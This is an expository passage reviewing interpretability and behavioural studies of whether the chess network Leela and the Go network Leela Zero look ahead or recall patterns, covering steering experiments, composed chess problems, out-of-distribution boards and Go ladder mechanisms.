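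Sandmann and colleagues ran a causal test using *steering*, which adds a fixed list of numbers to every square's list at one layer. For each of 10,000 ordinary positions, they calculated the direction of change that would most increase a given preference in the final output. They then averaged these directions and steered Leela along or against the average. They chose the steering strength on half of a general set of 10,000 puzzles and measured its effect on the other half.

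The best result came from shifting Leela's activations at layer 13 to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats. This raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. On the full set, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. Sandmann and colleagues then applied the same setting to the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, after removing any overlap, and Leela solved 71.7% of them. Random shifts of the same size had much less effect.

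This is good evidence that something like a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that the push uncovers a solution Leela had already worked out. In the general set, the push recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Judging by these figures, the never-solved puzzles account for nearly half of the gain, roughly 240 of the 519. No layer had ranked their solutions first, so the push can't have solved them by returning Leela to a move it had ranked first earlier.

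A simpler explanation is that steering makes Leela play more aggressively, which puzzles reward. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela replaces it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that puzzles conflict with cautious play by design. They also checked whether steering works only because the safety terms distinguish forcing moves. Terms that distinguish these moves more sharply tended to steer better, but three of the four safety terms steered better than this relationship predicts. So steering does more than favour forcing moves, though more aggressive play could still explain much of the effect.

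Steering at layer 2 towards exposing the enemy king supports the override more directly. It works almost as well as the push at layer 13. In the 240 forgotten puzzles it recovered, the solution's probability stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds came in the last layer. If the steering had helped Leela find new tactics, we'd expect the solution's probability to rise earlier.

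### What the training search would have recommended

Leela's policy network learns to imitate a search. If that search had also preferred quiet moves in these positions, the network would be doing what it was trained to do, and the fault would lie with the training objective.

Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the search on each forgotten puzzle, with the settings used to generate Leela's training data. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. They also used Leela's training loss to measure how far its move probabilities were from these visit shares, which are its training target. The policy from layer 13 was closer to the target than the final policy in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones.

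The training objective would therefore have rewarded the solution, so Leela fails in these positions by the standard it was trained on. Sandmann and colleagues think the positions probably never came up in training, and suggest that Leela learned a preference that works well in ordinary games and applied it where it doesn't. That seems right, but it makes "a failure of the network" a narrower claim. Training minimises the average loss over many positions, so a habit that helps in most of them can persist despite a few bad failures. The network that generated the training games may also have been worse at finding these solutions than the one in the experiment.

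When Leela runs as a full engine, a small search corrects the last layer's mistake on most forgotten puzzles, and it does so faster if it uses the policy from layer 13.

| Positions evaluated | Solved with the final policy | Solved with the layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |

The search can recover because the value output usually indicates a win once the first move has been played. Leela's mean estimate of the solver's winning chances rises from 21.6% before the move to 75.6% after it.

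### An overruled algorithm or an outvoted pattern

In the queen capture example, Leela gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the move and 99.8% after it. This jump is hard to reconcile with the claim that Leela has already computed the solution. In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, p.b. looks for what chess players call calculation, or playing moves out in the mind. A network that had done this for the first move should already have much of the information that its value output reflects one move later.

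Sandmann and colleagues attribute the low estimate to Leela's own policy. Averaging the value output over the positions after each legal move, weighted by Leela's probability of playing it, gives a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The value output seems to reflect the mistakes that the policy would make. But it was trained on games in which a search chose the moves, and a search would usually find these solutions, so an accurate forecast of such games should be higher. The override could still be responsible for the low estimate, since both outputs are computed from the last layer's activations. Reading the value output after layer 13 would help to test this.

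The mates are the hardest cases for this account. If Leela had followed a line to checkmate, the safety of its own king and the loss of its queen would no longer matter. Yet in the mate in two that starts with a queen sacrifice on b1, Leela ends up giving the sacrifice 36.0% and a pawn move 36.1%. The recalled-motif account could explain this if the sacrifice had only the support of a familiar pattern, and other patterns narrowly outweighed it. The arithmetic models that Nikankin and colleagues studied go wrong in much the same way.

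But dropping a mate in later layers doesn't show that the network didn't look ahead. Leela's design doesn't mark any layer's adjustment as proven, so even the result of real look-ahead would be one contribution among many, and a strong enough preference for quiet moves could cancel it. On this view, both sides can agree about the last layer and still disagree about how the support for the solution arose. Most of the new experiments don't address that question.

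The cuts to L12H12 and L13H3 give the most direct evidence on this question. They show that information about the 3rd move helps keep the solution ahead of other moves in a substantial minority of the puzzles where the authors' account should fit best, so a crude preference for captures is an incomplete explanation. But the network could still be recalling a sacrifice motif that includes its follow-up move, so Sandmann and colleagues' claim that "the model computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it" is stronger than their evidence. The evidence better supports the claim that Leela often holds useful information about the winning line and that its late layers give this information too little weight.

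## Tests of behaviour on puzzles and unfamiliar positions

Interventions inside Leela show which information the network uses, but not how it arrived at that information. Researchers can also test its behaviour, checking whether its moves and evaluations fit together as look-ahead would predict. Jenner's project began partly from an argument about behaviour. In the post he and his colleagues published alongside their paper, he wrote that he had felt pretty convinced that a network this strong, and this good at puzzles, had to do something search-like. In September 2024, p.b. tested Leela's behaviour and drew nearly the opposite conclusion.

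### Composed problems with one winning move

p.b.'s test relied on Leela's two outputs. If Leela chooses the knight sacrifice on g6 because it has found the mate, its value output should also put White's winning chances close to 100%. If it chooses the sacrifice because the pattern looks promising, the value output may stay moderate or even low.

p.b. used composed chess problems, which people invent as puzzles rather than take from games. They look unlike most of Leela's training positions, and composers try to make the solutions hard to guess. p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. After removing those with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, p.b. had 54,424 in which White moves and wins.

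Many of these problems still made a poor test, because White is so far ahead that almost any sensible move wins and the difficulty is finding the *fastest* mate, which Leela's training doesn't reward. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in DeepMind's searchless networks, which learn to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances. Their training data counted every forced mate as 100%, and in one game a network passed over a mate in three for a mate in five.

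Leela's first choice was correct in slightly more than half of the problems. This is far better than chance, but the other results didn't look like calculation:

- Leela solved longer mates *more* often than shorter ones. People and search programs find the opposite, since a mate in two is short enough to work out almost by brute force.
- When Leela chose the right move, it put White's winning chances at about 40% on average, whatever the length of the mate. When it missed the win, the average was about 30%.
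- Among the problems it solved, its average estimate of White's chances fell to zero as White's material deficit grew, although White wins in every one.

p.b. was looking for an "aha" effect, a jump in confidence when the network finds the win, and didn't find one. The estimates for solved and missed problems were spread out in much the same way. p.b. accepted that Leela might combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead, but thought the results ruled out deliberate calculation as a substantial source of its skill at puzzles.

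### Whether Leela guessed the first move

Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard for Leela. He suspected that in many of them the winning first move looks natural for other reasons, so Leela plays it without calculating why it works. A low evaluation would then be appropriate and wouldn't show that Leela's moves and evaluations are disconnected in general. For this reason, his group had used a weaker network to remove puzzles with guessable first moves.

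This explains the average well. Suppose Leela rates a mate it has found at 100%, and rates the problems it merely guesses at 30%, like the ones it misses. An average of 40% would then mean that it had found the mate in about one in seven of the solved problems (0.14 × 100 + 0.86 × 30 ≈ 40). The fraction would be larger if guessed problems had lower ratings than missed ones. So the result limits how often Leela both finds a mate and reflects it in its evaluation, but it doesn't show that this never happens.

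Jenner's reply also implies that solving a hard problem is weak evidence of look-ahead if Leela gets most of these first moves from what looks natural. Jenner seemed comfortable with this, and thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. He objected mainly to the claim that p.b. had ruled out a larger role.

p.b. had considered using a weaker network as a filter but expected a different objection, that the filter would pick out puzzles that networks are bad at and then show that a bigger network is bad at them too. This would be a fair complaint if p.b. wanted to measure how many problems Leela solves. It matters less for the agreement between move and evaluation. The relevant problems there are those that Leela solves and the weaker network doesn't, and a low evaluation on them would be harder to dismiss as the result of a lucky guess. The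 filter could still favour positions with a large material deficit, which would pull the evaluation down for a separate reason.

A different comparison would avoid most of this. A researcher could pair each solved problem with a near-copy in which one small change, such as an extra defender, refutes the mate. The material would be almost the same in both. If Leela evaluated the original clearly higher, its evaluation would depend on whether the mate works, even if the original stayed at 40%. Jenner and colleagues used such pairs in their patching experiments, but nobody seems to have applied them to composed problems.

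### Whether the evaluation has access to what the move uses

p.b.'s test assumes that whatever Leela uses to choose a move is also available to its value output. Both outputs read the same final layer, but they read it differently. The score of the knight move comes from the contents of the two squares it moves between. In the recent Leela network that Monroe and colleagues describe, the value head first averages the lists of all 64 squares, and then computes the chances of a win, draw and loss from that average. Information that sits on g6 alone makes up one sixty-fourth of it.

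A network can get around this by spreading its evaluation across the board. Lin and colleagues found a feature in the last layer of a network of this kind that is active on every square, nearly always in positions that the network evaluates as close to won. Spreading the evaluation takes at least one step, which the move output doesn't need. In the knight sacrifice, head L12H12 brings information about h4 to g6 in layer 12, so only layers 13 and 14 can use it in evaluating the whole position. This may be one reason the evaluation lags behind the move, but that is a guess based on the design, and the network p.b. tested may have a different value head.

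Jenner and colleagues found that interfering with the third move also lowers Leela's estimate of a win. The two outputs therefore share information about future moves in at least some positions, so the separation can't be complete, and p.b.'s result needs another explanation besides a lack of access.

The estimates may fall to zero in the problems with the largest deficits because such positions are rare in training. Leela's value output is trained on the results of games, and a side that is a queen and a rook behind nearly always loses. An evaluation that relies heavily on material will therefore be right so often that training does little to correct it in the exceptional cases. But this explanation doesn't do much to defend look-ahead in p.b.'s sense. Material doesn't matter when there is a forced mate, and a network that evaluated the position by playing the line out would not need similar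 examples.

Rarity also can't be the full explanation, because something similar happens in puzzles from ordinary games. Miłosz and colleagues took the 191-million-parameter Leela network and trained it further through self-play without search. They then selected the positions from 100,000 Lichess puzzles where the original network chose a wrong move and the new one chose the right move. Before the extra training, the median difference between the estimated chances of a win and a loss in these positions was 0.02, or almost level. The extra training raised the probability the network gave the winning move by about 40 percentage points on average, but the median evaluation only rose to between 0.08 and 0.10, which is still nearly even.

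This is the dissociation that p.b. described, in more familiar positions. It also shows why a network's evaluations are shaky evidence of its method. Two thousand steps of training were enough to make the winning move the network's top choice, and it's unlikely that the network learned to calculate these lines in that time. The policy and value outputs can change at different rates. In the six positions that Miłosz and colleagues examined individually, the original network's value output usually distinguished the winning move from the one the network had played, but only after each move was made on the board.

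p.b.'s experiment therefore gives good evidence against one specific picture, in which Leela plays out a line, recognises the win and bases both outputs on it. It says much less about whether the move output uses a partial form of look-ahead that never becomes a verdict on the whole position.

### Longer mates from real games

The finding that longer mates are easier doesn't hold outside composed problems. Miłosz and colleagues tested the same Leela network, before any further training, on forced mates from Lichess. They used 20,000 positions for each length up to mate in four and 4,465 for mate in five, and counted a puzzle as solved only if the network's first choice kept the forced mate at every turn.

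| Forced mate in | Whole line solved | Implied accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

Longer lines offer more chances for a mistake, so the figures in the middle column would fall even if every move were equally hard. The last column roughly corrects for this by dividing each figure by the one above it, which assumes that the mate remaining after a correct first move is as hard as a typical mate of that length. After this correction, first moves are still harder to find in longer mates.

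p.b. had offered an explanation for the opposite trend in composed problems, that the composer of a short mate has few moves to work with and puts the surprise into the first one. That seems likely, but it weakens the argument. If composers make short problems harder on purpose, the trend mostly measures what composers do. (p.b. could reply that surprise shouldn't matter to a network that calculates.) The two tests also used different Leela networks, and p.b. counted only first moves.

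Limited look-ahead would produce the decline in the table, but so would recall of tactical patterns, since long forced mates are rarer in real games and the network has had less practice with them. The scoring may also contribute, because it counts a slower mate as a failure and longer mates probably leave more room for other winning moves. A sharp drop at a particular length might have suggested a look-ahead procedure running out of layers, but the table shows none.

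An accuracy of 99.94% on mates in one still means about 12 failures in 20,000 positions. Lin and colleagues analysed one such failure, in which White can mate by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave the mate 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture on g7, at 35.8%. When they removed White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, the figure for the mate rose to 91.7%. They got almost the same result by leaving the pawn on the board and suppressing the internal feature that marks it. They attribute the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defence.

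A mate in one involves no reply, so the network only has to check that the king can't escape. A program that tried each move and tested for checkmate would never miss one. In this position, the network combined the evidence for the mate with other evidence, and an irrelevant pawn changed the result. This resembles the cases where a mate appears in Leela's middle layers but another move is preferred in the last one.

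Lin and colleagues also measured how much the network's computations for its two leading moves overlap. For each move, they found the 100 internal features that influence its probability most. The two sets shared about 7% of their features on average, and under 2% in positions where the network was confident. In these confident positions, switching off a feature changed later features in the same move's set by 67% on average, and those in the rival move's set by under 2%. So the network seems to compute the two moves largely separately and compare them at the end. In Cruz's positions with two good lines, the shift from one line to the other could therefore come from the final step alone. A search could also compute several lines in parallel and compare them late, but it would have to compare how the lines end, and the overlap figures don't show whether the network does this.

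### What one move of outside help adds

If a network had already worked out the consequences of each move, evaluating the positions after those moves would improve its choice little. Ruoss et al. and Monroe et al. both measured this improvement by scoring the same networks in two ways on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, first by the policy output and then by evaluating the position after every legal move.

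| Network | Policy output, one pass | Value output, one pass per legal move | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela, tested by Ruoss and colleagues | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| Leela, convolutional | 82.1% | 92.5% | not reported |
| Leela, 191-million-parameter transformer | 93.5% | 97.2% | not reported |

The first two rows come from Ruoss and colleagues and the last two from Monroe and colleagues. Monroe and colleagues got scores about a point lower for one of the same DeepMind networks, so small differences between the two papers mean little. Within each row, one step of outside help removes more than half of the errors. The networks can often recognise that a position is won once the first move has been played, but can't reliably tell beforehand which move leads to it.

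This is again evidence against complete calculation, but not against limited look-ahead, which would also benefit from starting one move further along. As the first column shows, the strongest searchless network now solves so many of these puzzles in a single pass that the average score is no longer a good measure of a network's ability. Monroe and colleagues note that the set is close to saturated. Miłosz and colleagues built a harder set from puzzles rated 2400 or more, of which the same network solves 60.0%.

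They also found that a network can get better at puzzles while becoming weaker at full games. As a comparison for their self-play method, they trained the network for the same 2,000 steps directly on solutions to other puzzles. Its score on the hard set rose from 60.0% to 68.0%, by far the largest gain in the study, but its playing strength fell by about 258 Elo, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. They attribute this to the narrow choice of training positions. A network trained only on puzzles can learn to expect a combination in every position, which makes it play worse in ordinary ones.

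The result suggests that brief training mostly changes which moves the network is inclined to play, as steering Leela towards aggression did. If puzzle skill came from a general procedure for looking ahead, improving that procedure should also help in games. The result doesn't show how the network found candidate moves in the first place. When the original network got a puzzle position wrong, the solution was already its second choice in 71% of cases. Self-play training never corrected an error when the solution had started below 5% probability, as expected of a method that can only reinforce moves the network sometimes plays.

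### More layers at the same size

A transformer needs layers to work through a line step by step. Ruoss and colleagues noted that transformers may learn to unroll an iterative computation across their layers. To test this idea, they trained five versions of a searchless network with 9 million parameters each, making the deeper ones narrower to keep the total the same.

| Layers | Puzzles solved | Best move chosen in ordinary positions |
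|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

In a comment on Jenner and colleagues' post, the AI writer gwern put the limit at about eight layers, while Ruoss and colleagues put it at around 16. Ruoss and colleagues' results support gwern's estimate at least as well as their own. They scored each network on 1,000 puzzles, which gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points, more than the 1.8-point gain from 8 to 16 layers. The 4-layer network also did worse than the 2-layer one, which suggests that results vary between training runs.

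All five networks have the same number of parameters, so if playing well only required storing enough patterns, the jump between 4 and 8 layers shouldn't be so large. Some of what these networks do takes several steps in sequence, but the steps need not be moves. To recognise the knight sacrifice as a pattern, a network has to work out which squares the pieces attack, then whether the king has an escape, then whether anything can block the h-file, and each of these may take a layer or two.

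The plateau after 8 layers is mild evidence against look-ahead that grows with the number of layers. The evidence would be stronger if Ruoss and colleagues had separated short puzzles from long ones, because extra layers might help with long puzzles while the narrower layers hurt elsewhere. Their networks also take a position and one legal move at a time and rate that move, so an outside program has already done the first step of look-ahead. The comparison used networks with 9 million parameters and doesn't extend to the size of the study's largest network, which has 270 million parameters and 16 layers.

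Ruoss and colleagues argue that memorisation can't explain their results, because nearly every new game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in that data. This rules out a look-up table of whole positions, but the network could still be recalling tactical motifs, since each motif occurs in many positions.

### Unfamiliar boards and altered rules

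p.b. complained that a clean test would require control over the training data. The nearest thing to this is a study by Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's preferred move, using the positions that Ruoss and colleagues had released. First they removed all positions that a game can reach only through pawn promotion, such as those where a side has three queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These made up less than half a percent of the data. The network then had to play in such positions without ever having seen one, and nothing prevented it from choosing an illegal move.

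| Positions | Legal moves | Agrees with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
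| Boards with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network clearly learned how pieces move well enough to apply it to unfamiliar positions. On the unfamiliar puzzles, its only illegal moves were with pinned pieces, which may not move because they shield the king. It made this mistake in 4 of the 342 positions with a pin. This general knowledge is compatible with Leela either searching ahead or recalling tactical patterns.

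The puzzles bear more directly on the disputed question. The network found the whole solution in 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of unfamiliar ones, and with 1,000 puzzles in each group, a gap of this size could almost be chance. The network can therefore still find tactics when there is a third queen on the board. Looking ahead would explain this, but so would recalling patterns, because a combination on one side of the board usually works the same way whatever stands on the other. Distinguishing the two explanations would require puzzles in which the unfamiliar feature takes part in the combination, for instance as the piece that refutes it. The study doesn't sort its puzzles this way.

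In game positions, the network's agreement with Stockfish dropped by almost half when there were extra pieces. Part of this drop is an artefact. A puzzle has one good move, but a player with an extra queen may have many, and the network gets no credit for choosing a winning move other than Stockfish's. Mészáros and colleagues therefore checked whether the network's move was among Stockfish's ten best. It was in 94% of ordinary positions but only 43% of those with extra pieces, so much of the drop seems real.

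The last row gives the most telling result. Mészáros and colleagues built boards where White has two to four rooks and between 3 and 15 knights against a lone king. The network's move was among Stockfish's ten best only 13.8% of the time, perhaps no better than picking at random from the several dozen legal moves. With so many extra pieces, almost any move should keep White winning, so the network's choices may do little harm. But such boards probably have many short mates, which a procedure that checked where the king could go would find easily. A network that depends on familiar arrangements of pieces would do badly, as this one did.

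#### Chess960 and Horde

The network also played complete games of two variants. In one, Chess960, the back-rank pieces start in a shuffled order and the goal stays the same. The opponents were five versions of Stockfish, weakened by adding noise to their search. The network rated about 115 Elo above the skill level 2 version in standard chess and about 125 below it in Chess960, a drop of roughly 240 points. On Lichess, against people and bots, its ratings in the two games were almost identical, at 1550 and 1571.

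Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches in the same way whatever the starting position, while people rely on familiar patterns and also lose strength. This is plausible, and it makes Stockfish a useful control, because a network with a general look-ahead procedure should have lost less ground to it. However, a network could have a good procedure and still play worse, because even Stockfish has to judge the positions at the end of its lines, and a network's judgement of those positions comes from standard chess. The tournament games also began only after a strong Stockfish had played ten moves for each side, so the positions were less strange than the starting arrangement.

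In the other variant, Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The network chose legal moves 96% of the time but finished last in the tournament, with 31 wins in 250 games as White and 76 in 250 as Black. Its opponents were versions of Fairy-Stockfish, a program with built-in support for chess variants. The result is weak evidence about look-ahead, because the network's input doesn't indicate that the goal has changed, and ordinary Stockfish, which does search, can't play Horde at all.

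This study provides only limited evidence about Leela. The network it tested is much weaker, with a Lichess rating around 1550, and learned from a single best move per position, which is less effective than the alternatives. Ruoss and colleagues found that small networks trained that way solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for networks trained to rate moves. Nobody seems to have run the same tests on Leela, although most of them need only the released network and a set of unusual boards.

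### Helpmates and other proposals

At the end of their exchange, p.b. proposed fine-tuning Leela on *helpmates*, problems in which both sides cooperate to get one king mated. A network with a real look-ahead algorithm should learn these much faster than one without it. The pieces move as usual, so the algorithm would only have to choose the opponent's replies differently, but stored motifs that assume a hostile opponent would be nearly useless.

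p.b. expected the result to be hard to interpret, and Jenner agreed. He thought that Leela would learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition than to search. Leela already knows how pieces move and what a mated king looks like, and a new network would have to learn both. The two of them couldn't find an experiment on which they clearly made different predictions.

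It might be better to compare Leela with a network that has learned the rules and mating positions but has had no training on tactics, rather than with a new network. Researchers could also fine-tune Leela only on two-move helpmates and test it on three- and four-move ones. If Leela has a step it can repeat, some of the skill should carry over to the longer problems, whereas a network that learns each helpmate pattern separately should have to learn them almost from scratch.

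Two other proposals are still open. p.b. had a second set of puzzles from Lichess games and considered repeating the evaluation test on it, which would show how much of the original result depends on composed problems. p.b.'s earlier thought experiment, removing one motif from the mate labels, would need a new training run. This seems practical, since Mészáros and colleagues, in their study of promoted pieces, removed a whole class of positions and trained a large network on the rest. They selected the positions by material, and a similar filter could pick out a tactic, such as every position in which a bishop drops back to block a mating rook.

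## Ladders and large groups in Go

Most of the chess tactics in the experiments so far last only a few turns, and a network could store them whole. Go has a tactic that is much longer and also much simpler. A *ladder* is a forced zigzag capture that can run for about 60 moves, and its outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board. (In Go, too, each turn by one player counts as a move.)

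### How a ladder works

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, and the stones never move. The empty points directly next to a chain of connected stones are the chain's *liberties*. A player captures a chain by filling its last liberty.

Suppose Black (X) has a single stone on D4, next to white stones (O) on C4, C5 and D3. White plays E4, which leaves the black stone one liberty, D5. Black extends to D5 and now has two liberties, D6 and E5. White takes D6, Black extends to E5, White takes F5, and so on. After nine moves the board looks like this:

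```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  . . . . O . . .
6  . . . O X X O .
5  . . O X X O . .
4  . . O X O . . .
3  . . . O . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
   A B C D E F G H
```

Black's chain again has one liberty, on F7. The same shape returns every four moves, one point higher and one point further right. If the path ahead is empty, the ladder runs into the edge of the board and White captures the whole chain after nearly 60 moves. But if a black stone is already on Q16, near the opposite corner, Black's chain connects to it on the 46th move and escapes, leaving White with weak stones along the ladder's path. Go players call the stone on Q16 a *ladder breaker*.

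A Go player has to know whether a ladder works before playing a move that depends on it. Ladders are a better test than short chess tactics of whether a network can read further ahead when it needs to, because a ladder repeats the same step and can be short or very long. In chess, the evidence that Leela represents future moves becomes thin around the seventh move ahead. Each side in a ladder has only one sensible move at a time, so the network doesn't have to choose between many lines. The start of a ladder also looks the same whether it works or not, so recognising the local shape isn't enough.

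### Three ways to judge a ladder

A network could play the ladder out internally, computing the position after each move until the chain escapes or is captured. This would be look-ahead even in p.b.'s strict sense.

A network could also scan the diagonal. In the forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, started by MikeKyle, a user called moha described how this might work. The network finds the closest stone along the ladder's path and the closest stone along the neighbouring diagonal, then checks which colour comes first. Human players have a similar shortcut, the "rule of six", under which only stones in a band six points wide can affect the ladder. moha thought such a rule was just barely within reach of training, because it takes several layers to pass along the intermediate results.

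The network could instead recall familiar arrangements, for example that a ladder heading for a corner usually fails if the opponent holds that corner. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every point, so it doesn't need a separate pattern for each place where a ladder can start. If a breaker can sit anywhere in a band six diagonals wide and twelve points long, it has 72 possible places, or 288 over the four directions in which a ladder can run. A network could store that many cases, although several stones in the path would multiply them.

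The diagonal scan is hard to classify as either search or recall. It is an algorithm that handles both long and short ladders, but it doesn't represent future moves or compare lines of play. It predicts what will happen 46 moves later from the stones currently on the board. It can do this because a ladder repeats the same shape, so the outcome depends only on the stones in its path.

The three methods also need different numbers of layers. Each convolutional layer passes information one point, straight or diagonally, so information about a breaker on Q16 needs 12 layers to reach E4. Leela Zero, the Go program that Leela Chess Zero grew out of, has one opening layer followed by blocks of two layers each. Information can travel 11 points in a 5-block version and across the whole board in a 9-block version. A scan could advance one diagonal step per layer. A play-out must work through four moves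 per diagonal step, so if each move takes at least one layer, reaching Q16 would take 46 layers, or about 23 blocks. The layer at which the answer appears is therefore a clue to which method the network uses.

### Inside Leela Zero

Du and colleagues (2023) looked for this answer in Leela Zero's largest network, which has 40 blocks and about 47 million parameters. Its input consists of the stones on the board over the last eight moves and whose turn it is, so it has to learn about ladders from training. After each block, the network holds 256 *channels*, each with 361 numbers, one per point of the board.

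The researchers built pairs of positions that contained the start of a ladder and differed only in whether a breaker, a single stone, stood in the ladder's path. Across 50 pairs, and without search, the network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% when there was no breaker and 3.4% when there was one. The researchers then ran the network on the board without a breaker, patched in values from the board with one, and measured how far the move's log-probability shifted towards its level on the board with the breaker. A score of 100% would mean that the patched values account for the whole difference.

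Patching one channel at a time throughout the network had an effect of less than 1% for 104 of the 256 channels. Patching channel 118 in the first five blocks alone, which changes only 1,805 numbers, moved the network's judgement 79.9% of the way, enough to lower a probability of about 40% to about 6%. The next most influential channel, patched in the same blocks, had an effect of 15.7%.

The signal also appears early. In one example, information about the breaker needs at least four blocks to reach the ladder move, and the two boards' values in channel 118 clearly differ by the fifth block. The breaker is roughly seven or eight points away, which is about 30 moves into the ladder. Five blocks contain ten layers, so the network would have to play out about three moves per layer. That makes a move-by-move play-out very unlikely, whereas a scan could easily be done in five blocks.

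Channel 118 isn't specific to ladders either. When the researchers moved a black stone to remove the ladder, the network's move probabilities changed completely, but channel 118 looked almost the same. It seems to record what lies along a diagonal whether or not there is a ladder, and later blocks must combine this with some recognition that a ladder has started. A diagonal scan would need this kind of intermediate result.

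But the study doesn't show how the network computes channel 118. The team traced it to 154 combinations of channel and block in the first four blocks, which together recovered only 31.5% of the ladder judgement, less than half of the channel's own effect. They also didn't work out how the network recognises the start of a ladder, and they tested only the simplest kind of ladder breaker.

Two other findings fit a general procedure less well. The network has a separate breaker signal for each of the four directions, so it has learned the same task four times. The team also used ladders of only two starting lengths, because the network was much less accurate on shorter and longer ones, which they attribute to how rarely long ladders appear in real games. A pure scan of the path ahead shouldn't depend on how much of the ladder is already on the board. The network may therefore scan for breakers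 with something like an algorithm but recognise ladders by familiarity.

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) had found that simple board patterns, including ladders, are easy to read from the early layers of two other Go networks. Its probes averaged 0.96 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This fits the early signal in Leela Zero, but detecting a ladder is much easier than judging whether it works, and the probes don't show whether the networks use the information. No interpretability study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have followed the ladder mechanism further.

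### Ladders in successive networks

Leela Zero's older networks are public, so Go players could watch this ability develop. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, xela tested seven of them on two positions in which White can start a ladder from the lower left. The ladder works in the first position, but black stones in the upper right break it in the second. The table gives the probability each network assigned, before any search, to starting the ladder.

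| Network | Blocks | Ladder works | Ladder fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% |

The networks with up to 20 blocks gave the move about the same probability in both positions, so the breaker had almost no effect on their predictions. The breaker is 12 points away, just beyond the reach of the 5-block networks' convolutions, but the 10-, 15- and 20-block networks had more than enough layers to reach it. Since the largest network forms its breaker signal in the first few blocks, the smaller ones probably lacked training rather than layers, although the breakers in the study of that network may have been closer. The 40-block network was both larger and from later in training, so xela's comparison can't separate the effects of size and training.

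Search helped the smallest networks more than the middle ones. With 2,000 positions to examine, the 5- and 6-block networks rejected the broken ladder, but the 10-, 15- and 20-block networks still chose it. The 10-block network followed the ladder part of the way and estimated White's chances at 79% before the ladder reached the breaker, and the search then turned to other moves. Partly learned judgement did more harm than poor judgement because the search uses the network's estimates to decide where to look.

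The value output could also be very late to reflect how a ladder ends. In the working ladder, one move before White's decisive move next to its own stones in the upper right, the 6-block network gave Black a 69% chance of winning. After that move, it gave White almost 100%.

Another forum member, Uberdude, doubted that the 40-block network reads ladders, and thought it might have learned only that ladders heading for an enemy corner are bad. Uberdude suggested moving the breaker one point at a time until it no longer blocks the path, to see how sharply the network's judgement changes. That would be a good way to tell whether the network scans the ladder's path or recognises a familiar arrangement, but xela's published tests don't include it.

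A third member, ez4u, found a case in which a slightly later network went wrong. White had started the working ladder, and Black answered with a stone on an unusual point directly in its path. The network preferred a reply close to that stone, which left the ladder broken. After examining 1.3 million positions, the search had tried Black's escape only three times. When ez4u put the escaping move on the board, White's estimated chances began to fall. A reliable diagonal scan should have caught this, so the network's ability probably has gaps even when the breaker is a single stone, though this is only one position.

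### Supplying the answer from outside

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source program that works out ladders with ordinary code and gives the results to its network. Of the 18 input values for each point, three mark stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder (now, one turn ago and two turns ago), and one marks moves that catch the opponent in a ladder. Three more mark stones whose chain has one, two or three liberties. Because KataGo's network doesn't have to learn to read ladders, it is a poor subject for studying how networks learn to do so.

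The original AlphaGo had ladder inputs too. AlphaGo Zero omitted them to show that a program could reach top-level play without hand-crafted features, and Leela Zero also left them out. When Wu removed all of KataGo's Go-specific inputs, along with two small endgame optimisations, the program was about 160 Elo weaker after the same amount of computation. It would have needed about 1.55 times as much training to catch up. The experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of the ladder inputs.

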